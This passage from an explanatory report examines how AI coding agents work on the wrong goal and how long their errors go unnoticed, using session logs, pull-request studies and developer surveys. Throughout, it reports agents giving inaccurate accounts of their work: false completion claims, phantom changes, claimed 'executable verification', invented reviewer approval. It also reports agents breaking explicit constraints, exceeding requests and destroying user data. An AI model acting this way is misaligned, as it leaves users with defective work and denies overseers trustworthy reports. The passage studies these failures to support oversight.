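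Overall, however, the experts caught only 44% of the planted errors, even though each had already recorded an opinion of the same video. They also objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts often disagreed with one another, so some may have found a planted score acceptable. Still, forming an opinion beforehand does not guarantee that someone will notice a result that conflicts with it.

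Unwritten requirements probably also make errors harder to detect, because a written brief lets people check one item at a time. One participant in the Python experiment noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, although the brief required the function to handle this, so they tried it and found the defect. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud study of ten programmers, the easier assertions tended to be those whose parts people could match directly against the description of the function. Relying on intuition worked badly and played a part in 7 of the 11 wrong answers.

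A user with nothing written down can do this matching only against the agent's completion report, which describes the agent's version of the task.

Users also don't form some requirements until something brings them to mind. People who have never thought about residents' prices have no expectation that the aquarium answer could violate. Others adjust their wishes to fit what they get. One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six and decided that this was "probably good enough". That may be a sensible compromise, or it may be how people accept a wrong result without feeling that they missed something. In a survey of 73 experienced users by Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), *Babysitting AI Agents*, people rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, but the survey collected their opinions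 and didn't test whether they could detect the failures.

Which argument is right probably depends on the requirement. Someone who clearly pictured page links will notice they are missing as soon as they use the page, so users may well catch far more than 39% of such errors. A mistaken assumption about where a family lives isn't visible in a dollar figure, so users may do much worse with errors of that kind. None of these experiments measures either rate, partly because researchers can't give a participant an intention the way they can add a defect to a program. They could ask people to bring their own tasks and privately write down what they want, then have an agent carry out a different reading of the request. But writing the requirement down might make people more likely to notice that the agent had missed it.

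## What logs of real coding sessions show

Logs of real work avoid one problem with experiments, because the people in them are pursuing their own goals. A developer who asks an agent for page links actually wants them, and has reason to complain if the agent doesn't add them. The study by Tang and colleagues that supplied the pagination example collected thousands of such complaints. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, which are project folders that also store the history of changes to the code.

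Of these sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with an agent as files in the project. The other 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions recorded with a tool called Entire.io. The developers in both sets had chosen to publish their logs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026.

### From complaint to data point

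Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns that were visible in the developer's messages, such as a correction or a report that something still didn't work. They had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. For each breakdown, the model had to write a description and quote the messages that supported it.

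The first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them unfounded. The model sometimes flagged actions the developer hadn't objected to, or reported that the agent had skipped work that might have happened outside the saved chat. In a second pass, the model checked each description against its quotations and kept 16,118 episodes.

Two experts reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine (95% confidence interval: 89% to 96%). Annotators also reread 30 sessions to check for missed episodes and gave the method an average score of 1.77, where 2 meant it had found them all. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the process on 500 sessions, they got 362 episodes, compared with 340 from GPT-5.4. The method therefore seems to find complaints reliably.

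In about a fifth of the records the researchers threw out, roughly 2,700, the model had judged that the agent misread the developer's intention, but the record contained no objection from the developer. In some of these cases, the developer was probably happy with the result and the model's standard was too strict. In others, the agent may have done the wrong thing without anyone noticing. The researchers had to drop both kinds because they couldn't tell from the log which was which.

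### Misread requests and inaccurate reports

The table shows what went wrong in the 16,118 episodes, overall and separately for code editors and the command line. Developers tend to work closely alongside the agent in a code editor and more often hand over a larger task at the command line.

| | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
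| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. The percentages correspond to about 21 misread requests and 18 inaccurate reports for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. The model that labelled the episodes attributed 44.10% of the misreadings to a gap in the developer's instructions. Its labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time, so the 44.10% figure is approximate.

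Counting only the episodes labelled as both a misread intent and an inaccurate report would leave out some of the clearest cases of agents reporting success on the wrong task. The pagination episode is labelled only as a misread intent, because the study defines an inaccurate report as one that conflicts with the actual state of the agent's work, and the memes page did have infinite scroll. The agent that changed the slide format and reported it as fixed didn't get the inaccurate-report label either.

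In the double-labelled episodes, the agent misread the request and also misdescribed its own work. These are probably undercounted, because the model assigning the labels had instructions to use only one where possible. The misread-intent label alone is a better indicator of work on the wrong goal, although it can include episodes in which the agent never claimed to have finished.

In 27.56% of the inaccurate reports, or about 1,000 episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint that the developer had explicitly stated. Typically, it reported that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

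In one of the inaccurate reports, mentioned earlier, an agent confirmed that 10 out of 10 tasks were in place just before the developer hit a database error. The developer had asked for a second, item-by-item check of "task 211". The agent replied that it had gone through the documentation checklist and the relevant code and carried out "executable verification". The developer then tried to add an extra IP address, but this failed because the database had no column called "extra_ips".

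The error suggests that the code relied on a column that nobody had added to that database. An agent could tick off every item on a checklist without discovering this, but the developer found it by using the feature. The agent may have checked whether the checklist was complete instead of whether the feature worked. Tang and colleagues label the cause impossible to determine.

### Objections after nearly half of all prompts

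*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset that supplied part of the evidence above. By September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% when interruptions while the agent was working are included. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

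Tang and colleagues found much lower rates, about 13 episodes per 100 user messages in code editors and 5 at the command line. The difference is probably mostly due to what the researchers counted. Baumann and colleagues include any message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure, even if the user is only supplying a missing detail. Tang and colleagues told their model to record only problems that materially held the developer up, and several complaints about one mistake could count as a single episode. Depending on the definition, agents go wrong after between one in 20 and one in two messages.

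Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, then read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions themselves. Two problems were especially common in these sessions. Either the user interrupted before the agent had produced anything useful, or the agent's work was "entirely unrelated to the user's actual request".

In another example from the dataset, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

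In the dataset, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Users deleted another 29.8%. In the first release of *SWE-chat*, which had 6,000 sessions, 44% survived. Agents may have improved, but the mix of agents also changed, with Claude Code's share of sessions falling from 85% to 69%.

Survival is an uncertain measure of code quality, because a developer may delete experimental code that worked or keep code without looking at it closely. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, the survival rate rose to 65.0%. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny.

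A security scan found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. This gives some reason to suspect that the mostly agent-written code received less scrutiny, but the two groups of commits may come from different kinds of software. The scan also did not test whether the code did what the user wanted.

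### Errors that leave no complaint

An error appears in the data of Tang and colleagues only if the developer noticed it and said so. Suppose agents make e errors per 100 messages, users notice a share n of them, and users mention a share s of those they notice. The number of recorded errors is then

recorded = e × n × s.

The logs record only the errors that users notice and mention, so the same log could result from very different numbers of actual errors. At 5 recorded errors per 100 messages, roughly the command-line rate, users would have noticed about 6 errors if they mention 80% of those they notice. If they notice 90% of all errors, the agents made about 7, and fewer than one went unnoticed. If they notice only 39%, as participants did with the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agents made about 16, and nearly 10 went unnoticed.

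The score of 1.77 out of 2 measures how many complaints the researchers' method missed, so it doesn't account for problems that users overlooked and never complained about.

Some errors that users do notice are also missing from the logs, because a developer can correct the code by hand without telling the agent, or give up on the session. In SWE-chat, a session that produces nothing the user keeps usually leaves no public log. *AgentLogs* (2026), which describes a rival dataset, criticises SWE-chat for favouring successful sessions. The average success rating was 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues estimate that the true average would be 58.6 if missing, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each deserved a zero.

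*SWE-chat*, Stanford AIMS Lab's scored version of the data, counts a response as "accepted" unless the user's next message pushes back, so a wrong result that nobody notices also counts as accepted.

Another approach is to look for errors in the transcript whether or not the user complained. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions this way and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%, including false claims that a reviewing agent had approved the work. That figure excludes milder cases, which may partly explain why it is so far below the other study's 18 inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. The method can catch false claims that fooled the user, but it would probably miss most cases where an agent accurately reports doing the wrong task, because the transcript may contain nothing that contradicts the report.

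Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count failures that users didn't mention by having a language model assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One of their most common categories, the "silent mismatch", is essentially wrong-goal work in a chat. The model gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, and neither the user nor the model mentions the problem.

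The 79% share of failures without a complaint is probably too high for coding sessions. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain about the response. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. Software development was also the subject most strongly associated with visible failures, perhaps because code that doesn't work is hard to ignore.

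Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still "invisible". We can learn little from the second result, because no user was there to object to the new answers. The method also relies on a language model to decide what each user wanted, and that model could accept a plausible misreading too.

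### Fewer complaints per message

Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, with a trend line that drops by about 12 episodes per 100 messages. Better agents may explain the drop, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, made up more of the later data. Users may also have checked less as they came to trust their agents, which would reduce n in the formula even if the agents made as many errors as before.

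Over the same period, inaccurate reports became a larger share of the episodes, but they may not have become more common. For example, using invented numbers, if episodes fell from 12 to 6 per 100 messages while the share of inaccurate reports rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would fall from 2.4 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

The shift to the command line may also explain part of this trend, because inaccurate reports make up a larger share of the episodes there. When the researchers analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant. The evidence that inaccurate reports are becoming a bigger part of the problem is therefore weaker than the overall trend suggests. The evidence is stronger for broken constraints, whose share rose significantly in both settings.

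The logs only weakly support the earlier argument that misread requests will become a larger share of errors. That share rose slightly within each setting, but again the increase was not significant. The share of errors from faulty code fell, which is consistent with the argument.

### Small costs, paid by the user

In 90.50% of the recorded episodes, the only harm was the developer's lost effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused easily reversed damage to the code or some other part of the system. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to undo. In one of these, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed the existing user data. The agent's next attempt would have deleted the user accounts again.

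These percentages are uncertain because the severity labels matched the experts' judgment only 64% of the time, the lowest accuracy of any label in the study. Claude Opus 4.8 often drew the line between wasted effort and reversible damage differently. Tang and colleagues say that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% with either model, but the rate could still be well above 0.07%.

The "effort and trust" category is also broader than it sounds. It includes task 211, even though the study calls the missing database column a "production-impacting defect". The episode counts as causing no damage because the agent's false report didn't create the defect. But if the developer hadn't tried the feature, the report could have helped the defect reach other people.

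The logs are good evidence about the time lost to errors that somebody caught, usually soon enough to complain about them in the same session, but they contain almost nothing about errors that went unnoticed. In the invented example from earlier, a visible failure took 25 minutes to deal with and an unnoticed one took 300.

It is harder to establish who fixed the errors, because only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) show a resolution. Others may also have been resolved, since developers seldom write back to say that something now works. Among the episodes that show a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49%, and the developer took over in 5.52%. The agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%, or about 45 episodes.

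Agents probably correct more than 3% of their errors, because the researchers built the dataset from complaints, which usually leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed before the user wrote anything. Agents also did better when their tools showed them the problem. They corrected themselves in about a fifth of the resolved cases in which they had run a command incorrectly. The terminal often reports such an error at once, but it can't show an agent that the user wanted page links.

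Users' corrections probably helped keep the consequences minor. Tang and colleagues argue that most episodes did little harm because developers stepped in before the errors spread, and that this protection will weaken as people hand over longer tasks and watch less. The logs can't show what would have happened without the developers, but the command-line sessions are consistent with the argument. Of the cases where agents damaged something in those sessions, 31.03% affected other parts of the project and 7.82% affected outside systems, such as a live website. In code editors, where people follow the work more closely, the figures were 12.70% and 1.60%. Agents at the command line also tend to have more access to those systems, so closer supervision may account for only part of the difference.

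## How long errors stay in accepted work

Most of the errors in the session logs were caught within the same session, because the developer was there to complain. An error that isn't caught then can stay in the work for much longer.

The manager of a physiotherapy clinic is deciding whether to hire another therapist and asks an agent, "How long do patients wait for a first appointment?" She wants to know how long someone referred today will wait. The agent averages the waits of everyone who had a first appointment in February. This leaves out 140 less urgent patients who are still waiting because the clinic sees urgent cases first. The agent correctly reports that patients seen in February waited 19 days on average.

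| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent delivers its report. |
| 9 March | The manager puts the 19 days in the budget and decides not to hire. |
| 20 April | A colleague copies the number from the budget into a leaflet, which just says "average wait: 19 days". |
| 1 June | A patient who has waited 11 weeks complains and quotes the leaflet. |
| 10 June | After searching for a lost referral, the staff realise that the average left out everyone still waiting. |
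| 1 July | The clinic has a new figure, a new leaflet and a new budget. |

Nobody noticed the error for 91 days. Diagnosing it took another 9 days, and repairing it took 21 more. Redoing the calculation might take ten minutes. The rest of the repair time is spent correcting the leaflet and the budget, both produced after 2 March.

The person who finally notices an error may have had nothing to do with the original request. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes one incident in which an academic outside the firm found errors in an AI-assisted report after it was published.

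Researchers can rarely separate these three intervals. A software project's history shows when somebody added or changed a line, but usually not when anybody first suspected it was wrong. Nobody seems to have directly measured how long agents' work on the wrong goal goes unnoticed, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

### Silent failures in one agent system

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a single system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner as chat messages. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in this system, which lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu estimates that detecting such a failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

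People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing that something seemed off, such as a daily digest that looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none of the failures, partly because, as Wu points out, a failure that a test caught straight away wouldn't have counted as silent.

In one case, a job that wrote a weekly review couldn't reach its language model. A backup script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

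In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup to an external drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks, so the 60 days seem to include a long diagnosis as well as the time before anyone noticed. The operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

Most of these failures were faults in the surrounding software, and one person ran the whole system. The sample also includes only failures that someone noticed and fully investigated, so the longest-lasting ones may be missing. Some failures still lasted for weeks, even though the owner was reading messages meant for them and so had a fairly good chance of noticing a problem.

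### Descriptions that don't match the code

On a shared software project, an agent often reports completion by opening a pull request, a proposed code change with a written description. Other people can review the change before somebody merges it into the project. A reviewer who spots an error at this point keeps it out of the accepted work.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Its score checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions really changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were strongly mismatched. The method is crude, because on a hand-labelled sample only 74% of the pull requests the score flagged were real mismatches,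 and it found only 55% of the mismatches.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they were mismatched, compared with 16.0 hours if they were not.

These numbers probably overstate how well reviewers catch false descriptions, because 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and projects merged only 8 of those. The published breakdown implies that, without Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests and 82% of the others. That gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, though a gap remained when the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

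The types of mismatch help explain Copilot's numbers. The researchers classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were at least partly wrong:

| Type of mismatch | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom changes | 45.4% | The description claims changes that the code doesn't contain. |
| Understated scope | 22.0% | The description leaves out significant changes. |
| Placeholder | 18.8% | The description is generic or unfinished text. |
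| Five rarer types | 13.8% | Various |

Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Many of the rejected pull requests were therefore probably unfinished attempts, which a reviewer can reject quickly. Their rejection is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch a plausible false claim.

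The longer merge times are also weak evidence of scrutiny. They come from only 115 merged pull requests, and mismatched pull requests received an average of 0.42 reviews, compared with 0.74 for the others. Some mismatched pull requests may have just waited in a queue.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes a curated set of agent pull requests in which 57.7% of merges happened within six minutes of the pull request's creation. That leaves little time to compare the description with the code, although some developers may have checked the work before opening the pull request.

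A phantom change is an overclaim, and a reviewer can disprove it by checking the code. If an agent works on the wrong goal but describes its work accurately, as it did with the infinite scroll, the code will match the description.

Accepted work may not meet even a written request. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) looks at 536 reported problems for which a project had merged at least one linked pull request. For 60 of them (11%), none of the merged pull requests fixed the problem. Some of these pull requests were only supporting changes that may never have been presented as fixes, and people rather than AI agents may have written many of them.

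### Flaws that survive the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later fixes to 4,505 merged pull requests written by agents. Within 30 days, 4.5% received a fix that the researchers could verify, and about half of these fixes came in the first week. In the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

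These errors went through all three intervals in under a month. The study stops at 30 days, so it misses errors that took longer, and its first-week figure doesn't mean that people find half of all errors within a week. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) extends the period to 90 days. It reports that commits with AI-written code differed little from others after a week but had slightly more follow-up fixes over longer periods.

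Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic code checkers before and after each of about 302,600 AI-written commits to find the flaws it introduced. They then looked for those flaws in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 flaws they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

| Time since the commit | Flaws still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
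| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

Most flaws seem to disappear early, and the rest tend to stay. Assuming the newest flaws were six weeks old on average, about one in 10,000 would survive for nine months if people removed them at a steady rate, but more than one in five did. This is only a rough inference, because the groups come from different periods and mixes of projects.

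Most of these flaws were minor: 89.3% of those introduced by the AI-written commits were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it do anything wrong. A flaw can also disappear without anyone noticing it, for instance when a developer deletes the whole file. Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on code written by people, so the survival rate they found doesn't show that AI-written flaws last unusually long.

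Their individual cases give a better idea of how real errors come to light. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, the agent Devin wrote a function that used an undefined variable. The function would crash whenever that line ran, but it was only fixed 42 days later. The two dates don't show whether nobody used the function for weeks or somebody reported the crash early and the maintainers had other priorities.

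### Bugs that lie dormant for years

Errors can survive for a long time in code that many people use. For *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 4,068 bugs from 100 software projects, including the Python library NumPy. For each project, they chose a moment in its history when many known bugs existed at once. By then, the faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days, and the fix came another 293 days later.

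People probably wrote most of these lines. Lieret and colleagues published their paper at the end of November 2026, so even if a typical fix was brand new then, the faulty line would date from about October 2024. The date is rough because the calculation adds two medians, but coding agents wrote relatively little of the code in such projects at that time. The figures therefore show how long errors can last in established software generally, not how long agents' errors last.

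They probably also overstate the lifetime of a typical bug. A bug that lasts three years is much more likely to be present at any given moment than one that lasts a week. And a line can be old without having been wrong the whole time, since a change elsewhere in the project may have turned it into a bug.

The benchmark also offers some evidence that agents have more trouble finding bugs than fixing ones that somebody has already noticed and described. When Lieret and colleagues asked agents to find and fix the bugs without any hints, the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed only 4.7%. On a subset of 20 projects, it fixed 75.3% when the prompt included the users' original bug reports.

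People don't always fix known errors quickly, though. *SoK* (2026) reports a median of 35 days between the first observed crash and the fix for bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The mean was 138 days, and 13% of the bugs took more than a year. These times cover only diagnosis and repair, because an automatic testing system had already detected the crash. Wu's finding that repair is quick compared with detection may therefore depend on having an owner who can fix a problem as soon as they see it.

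Old bugs may now be surfacing faster. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) compares fixes to kernel code more than 180 days old from the last quarter of 2025 with those from the third quarter of 2026. Authors declared AI involvement in six of the earlier fixes and 30% of the later ones. Even without the declared fixes, the total rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level, and undeclared AI use may explain part of that. Better bug-finding should shorten the time that crashes and security holes stay hidden. It is less likely to reveal an error in a clinic's waiting times, where the calculation runs without a fault.

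### Conflicting evidence on agent code

Some studies find no sign that agents leave more errors behind than people do. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) took bug fixes by people and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. If an agent made 10% of a project's commits and its work was about as faulty as everyone else's, its commits should come just before about 10% of the fixes. The ratio of the actual share to this expected share was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, so all three agents' commits preceded bug fixes less often than expected.

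Assuming that the previous commit caused the bug is sometimes wrong, but in a check of 357 cases, this shortcut agreed with a more precise method 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person was responsible.

A bigger problem is that the ratio counts only fixes by people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests came from the same agent. If direct commits follow a similar pattern, the ratio misses most repairs of agents' errors. Most agent commits are also recent, so if their bugs stay dormant as long as those in SWE-sweep, many haven't surfaced yet.

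*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less so, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which followed 182 projects for about a year, found that agents' code received corrective changes at a 46% higher rate than people's code, though the overall rate of change was similar. Agents' code needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review.

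Researchers disagree partly because they measure differently. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they tracked lines that moved and whether they compared code only within the same project.

For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people or agents changed its code sooner than human code. Those analyses treated every line as independent evidence, even though a single commit can change hundreds of lines in one project. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still found a difference, no more than chance would produce. Comparisons within projects found no difference. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

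Another choice is whether to include files that were copied from elsewhere or generated by a program, which often change all at once. When they were included, the share of human lines that were later changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the share for agents hardly moved. Human code looked much less durable only because these files were counted.

Even a consistent result would be hard to interpret. As with the code in SWE-chat, work may survive only because nobody checked it closely. The clinic's calculation, for example, would have counted as durable for about a hundred days. A high rate of fixes may mean either more errors or quicker detection.

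### When there is no bug to find

The clinic's calculation never crashed, and a test of the average would have passed. Somebody could find the error only if they had a reason to compare the 19 days with what was happening to patients.

*SyzRetrospector* (2024), a study of automatic bug-finding in the Linux kernel, included a pilot study of 20 bugs that the testing tool took an average of 405 days to find. The bugs were findable for only about 74 of those days on average. For the rest, the tool had no way to reach them, for example because another bug was in the way. Similarly, when an agent works on the wrong goal, the error can be impossible to find until somebody needs what is missing.

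A simple model shows how much this can matter. If the need comes up k times a year and the user notices the problem on a share n of those occasions, the average time before anyone notices is roughly

1 / (k × n) years.

Visitors may want page links every day, so a developer who notices missing links half the time would find out within days. At the same rate, an accountant who needs a breakdown only once a year would take two years on average to notice it was missing, though the agent's mistake could be the same size. If nobody ever needs the missing thing, the error may do no harm.

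Most of the studies above would miss such errors even after someone had fixed them. If the developer of the memes page had added page links a month later, the project's history would probably show the change as a new feature rather than a fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only later pull requests with a "fix" label. Liu and colleagues used automatic checkers that look for known bad patterns in code, which don't include infinite scroll.

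Lieret and colleagues deliberately removed such errors. They kept a bug only if three language models all classified the right behaviour as something a reader could work out from the project's own files. This requirement excluded 40% of the candidates at that stage.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, reports that developers followed up their AI-labelled pull requests with a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often than their other pull requests. They also followed them up with a new feature 4.8 points more often. The researchers used new features to measure how busy the developers were, assuming that repairing defects wouldn't affect them. They subtracted one difference from the other and found no meaningful excess of fixes. This method could hide rework on the wrong goal if that rework was counted as a new feature.

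That correction is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but some of those new features may have been what the author originally wanted from the agent. The subtraction would then remove the effect of the agent's mistake along with the effect of being busy.

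## What surveys, user complaints and incident records say about the burden

A project's history can show when somebody fixed a line of code, but not how much effort people put into looking for errors, so researchers mostly have to ask them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They ran the survey in August and September 2026 and asked participants about the past month or their last typical month of work.

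| Answer | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code | 69% |
| Large or multi-file changes are difficult to review | 55% |
| It is difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code | 51% |
| I sometimes approve code I don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
| Agents often claim completion while parts are missing or broken | 41% |
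| Agents often produce plausible but incorrect output | 39% |
| Reviewing agents' code is generally not challenging | 2% |

These percentages are shares of people, not of tasks. "Often" combines the answers "often" and "very often", which one developer might use for one task in five and another for one in fifty. The 41% figure shows that false reports of completion are a familiar nuisance, but we can't compare it with the false-success rates from benchmarks.

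Wu and colleagues also asked developers why they had stepped in while an agent was working, and let them choose several reasons. The most common, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. 51% had stepped in because it changed more than they had requested, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These answers are the survey's closest evidence on agents pursuing the wrong goal, but they cover only the misunderstandings that developers spotted in time to interrupt.

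Of the developers who had stepped in over a misunderstanding, 66% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Agents seldom paused to ask questions in the SWE-chat logs, though many turns there presumably didn't require one.

The sample isn't representative of all developers. Wu and colleagues recruited some participants through social media and referrals, and others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Almost two-thirds lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. Anyone who had given up on agents was ineligible, so the survey leaves out people who may have found the burden too heavy.

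The researchers also had trouble with plausible-looking AI output in their own survey. They kept only 124 of the 492 submissions from social media and referrals, mostly because people had finished in under 13 minutes when the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. One rejected submission included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". Some fake responses may remain, but the main results were in the same direction in the Prolific group, where nobody had rushed.

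### Bugs accepted "at least once"

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, found through professional networks and Facebook groups. All but one (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

That sounds alarming, but it says little about how often this happens. Suppose that only one accepted change in 100 contains a subtle bug that later comes to light. The chance that a developer meets at least one such bug in 459 accepted changes is

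1 − 0.99^459 ≈ 0.99.

At two accepted changes per working day, nearly every developer would have accepted a buggy change from an AI agent after about one year of full-time use or two years of half-time use. Most developers have probably accepted one from a colleague too. The more informative result is that 78.5% had accepted buggy code from an agent more than once or twice.

Of the respondents, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. About half of the programmers with at least eight years of experience reported reading every line thoroughly, compared with roughly one in nine of those with less.

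People who said they read the code more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, with a correlation of −0.53. This correlation may overstate the benefit of careful reading, because people who like to think of themselves as careful may give flattering answers to both questions. But it could also understate the benefit, because people who barely read the code may never discover some of the bugs they accepted.

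One respondent reported merging a change after only a skim because the model had confidently explained its approach and listed the edge cases it claimed to handle. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me", they wrote. Another described a fix that had silently disabled input validation, an error that a quick demonstration can easily miss.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools, then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, but three people couldn't find the relevant code. Two others had typed almost no code but were just as fast as those who had written their own, because their teams' instruction files made the agent use a structure they already knew. The burden of review therefore depends partly on how familiar the code's structure is, even when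 the code is correct.

Cost could also discourage people from rejecting an agent's work. One developer had doubts about some output but accepted it, planning to fix any bugs later, because they had already paid for the tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for.

### Less work, but more demanding

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding, and half of respondents reported both. The most demanding activities were understanding and reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete.

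These answers are compatible, since an agent could save someone three hours of routine typing and add an hour of difficult checking, making the day shorter but more tiring. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. Less experienced developers reported both the highest productivity gains and the greatest difficulty reviewing agents' output.

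Such surveys are good evidence that people find checking hard, and of which parts they find hardest, but much weaker evidence of how much time agents save or add overall. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with them. The tools date from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time, but the result still shows that people can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. People can also overlook a burden, like the students whose reactions slowed when they used a chatbot but whose workload ratings didn't change.

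In the survey, developers who more often received plausible but incorrect output were somewhat less likely to say that agents justified their cost (a correlation of −0.26). This pattern held for 11 of the 12 agent problems in the survey, but for only one of the ten supervision activities. Developers seem to judge an agent's value mainly by the problems they see, and much less by how hard they have to look for them. If so, an agent whose errors go unnoticed could seem like better value than one whose errors are obvious.

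### "Workslop" and its price

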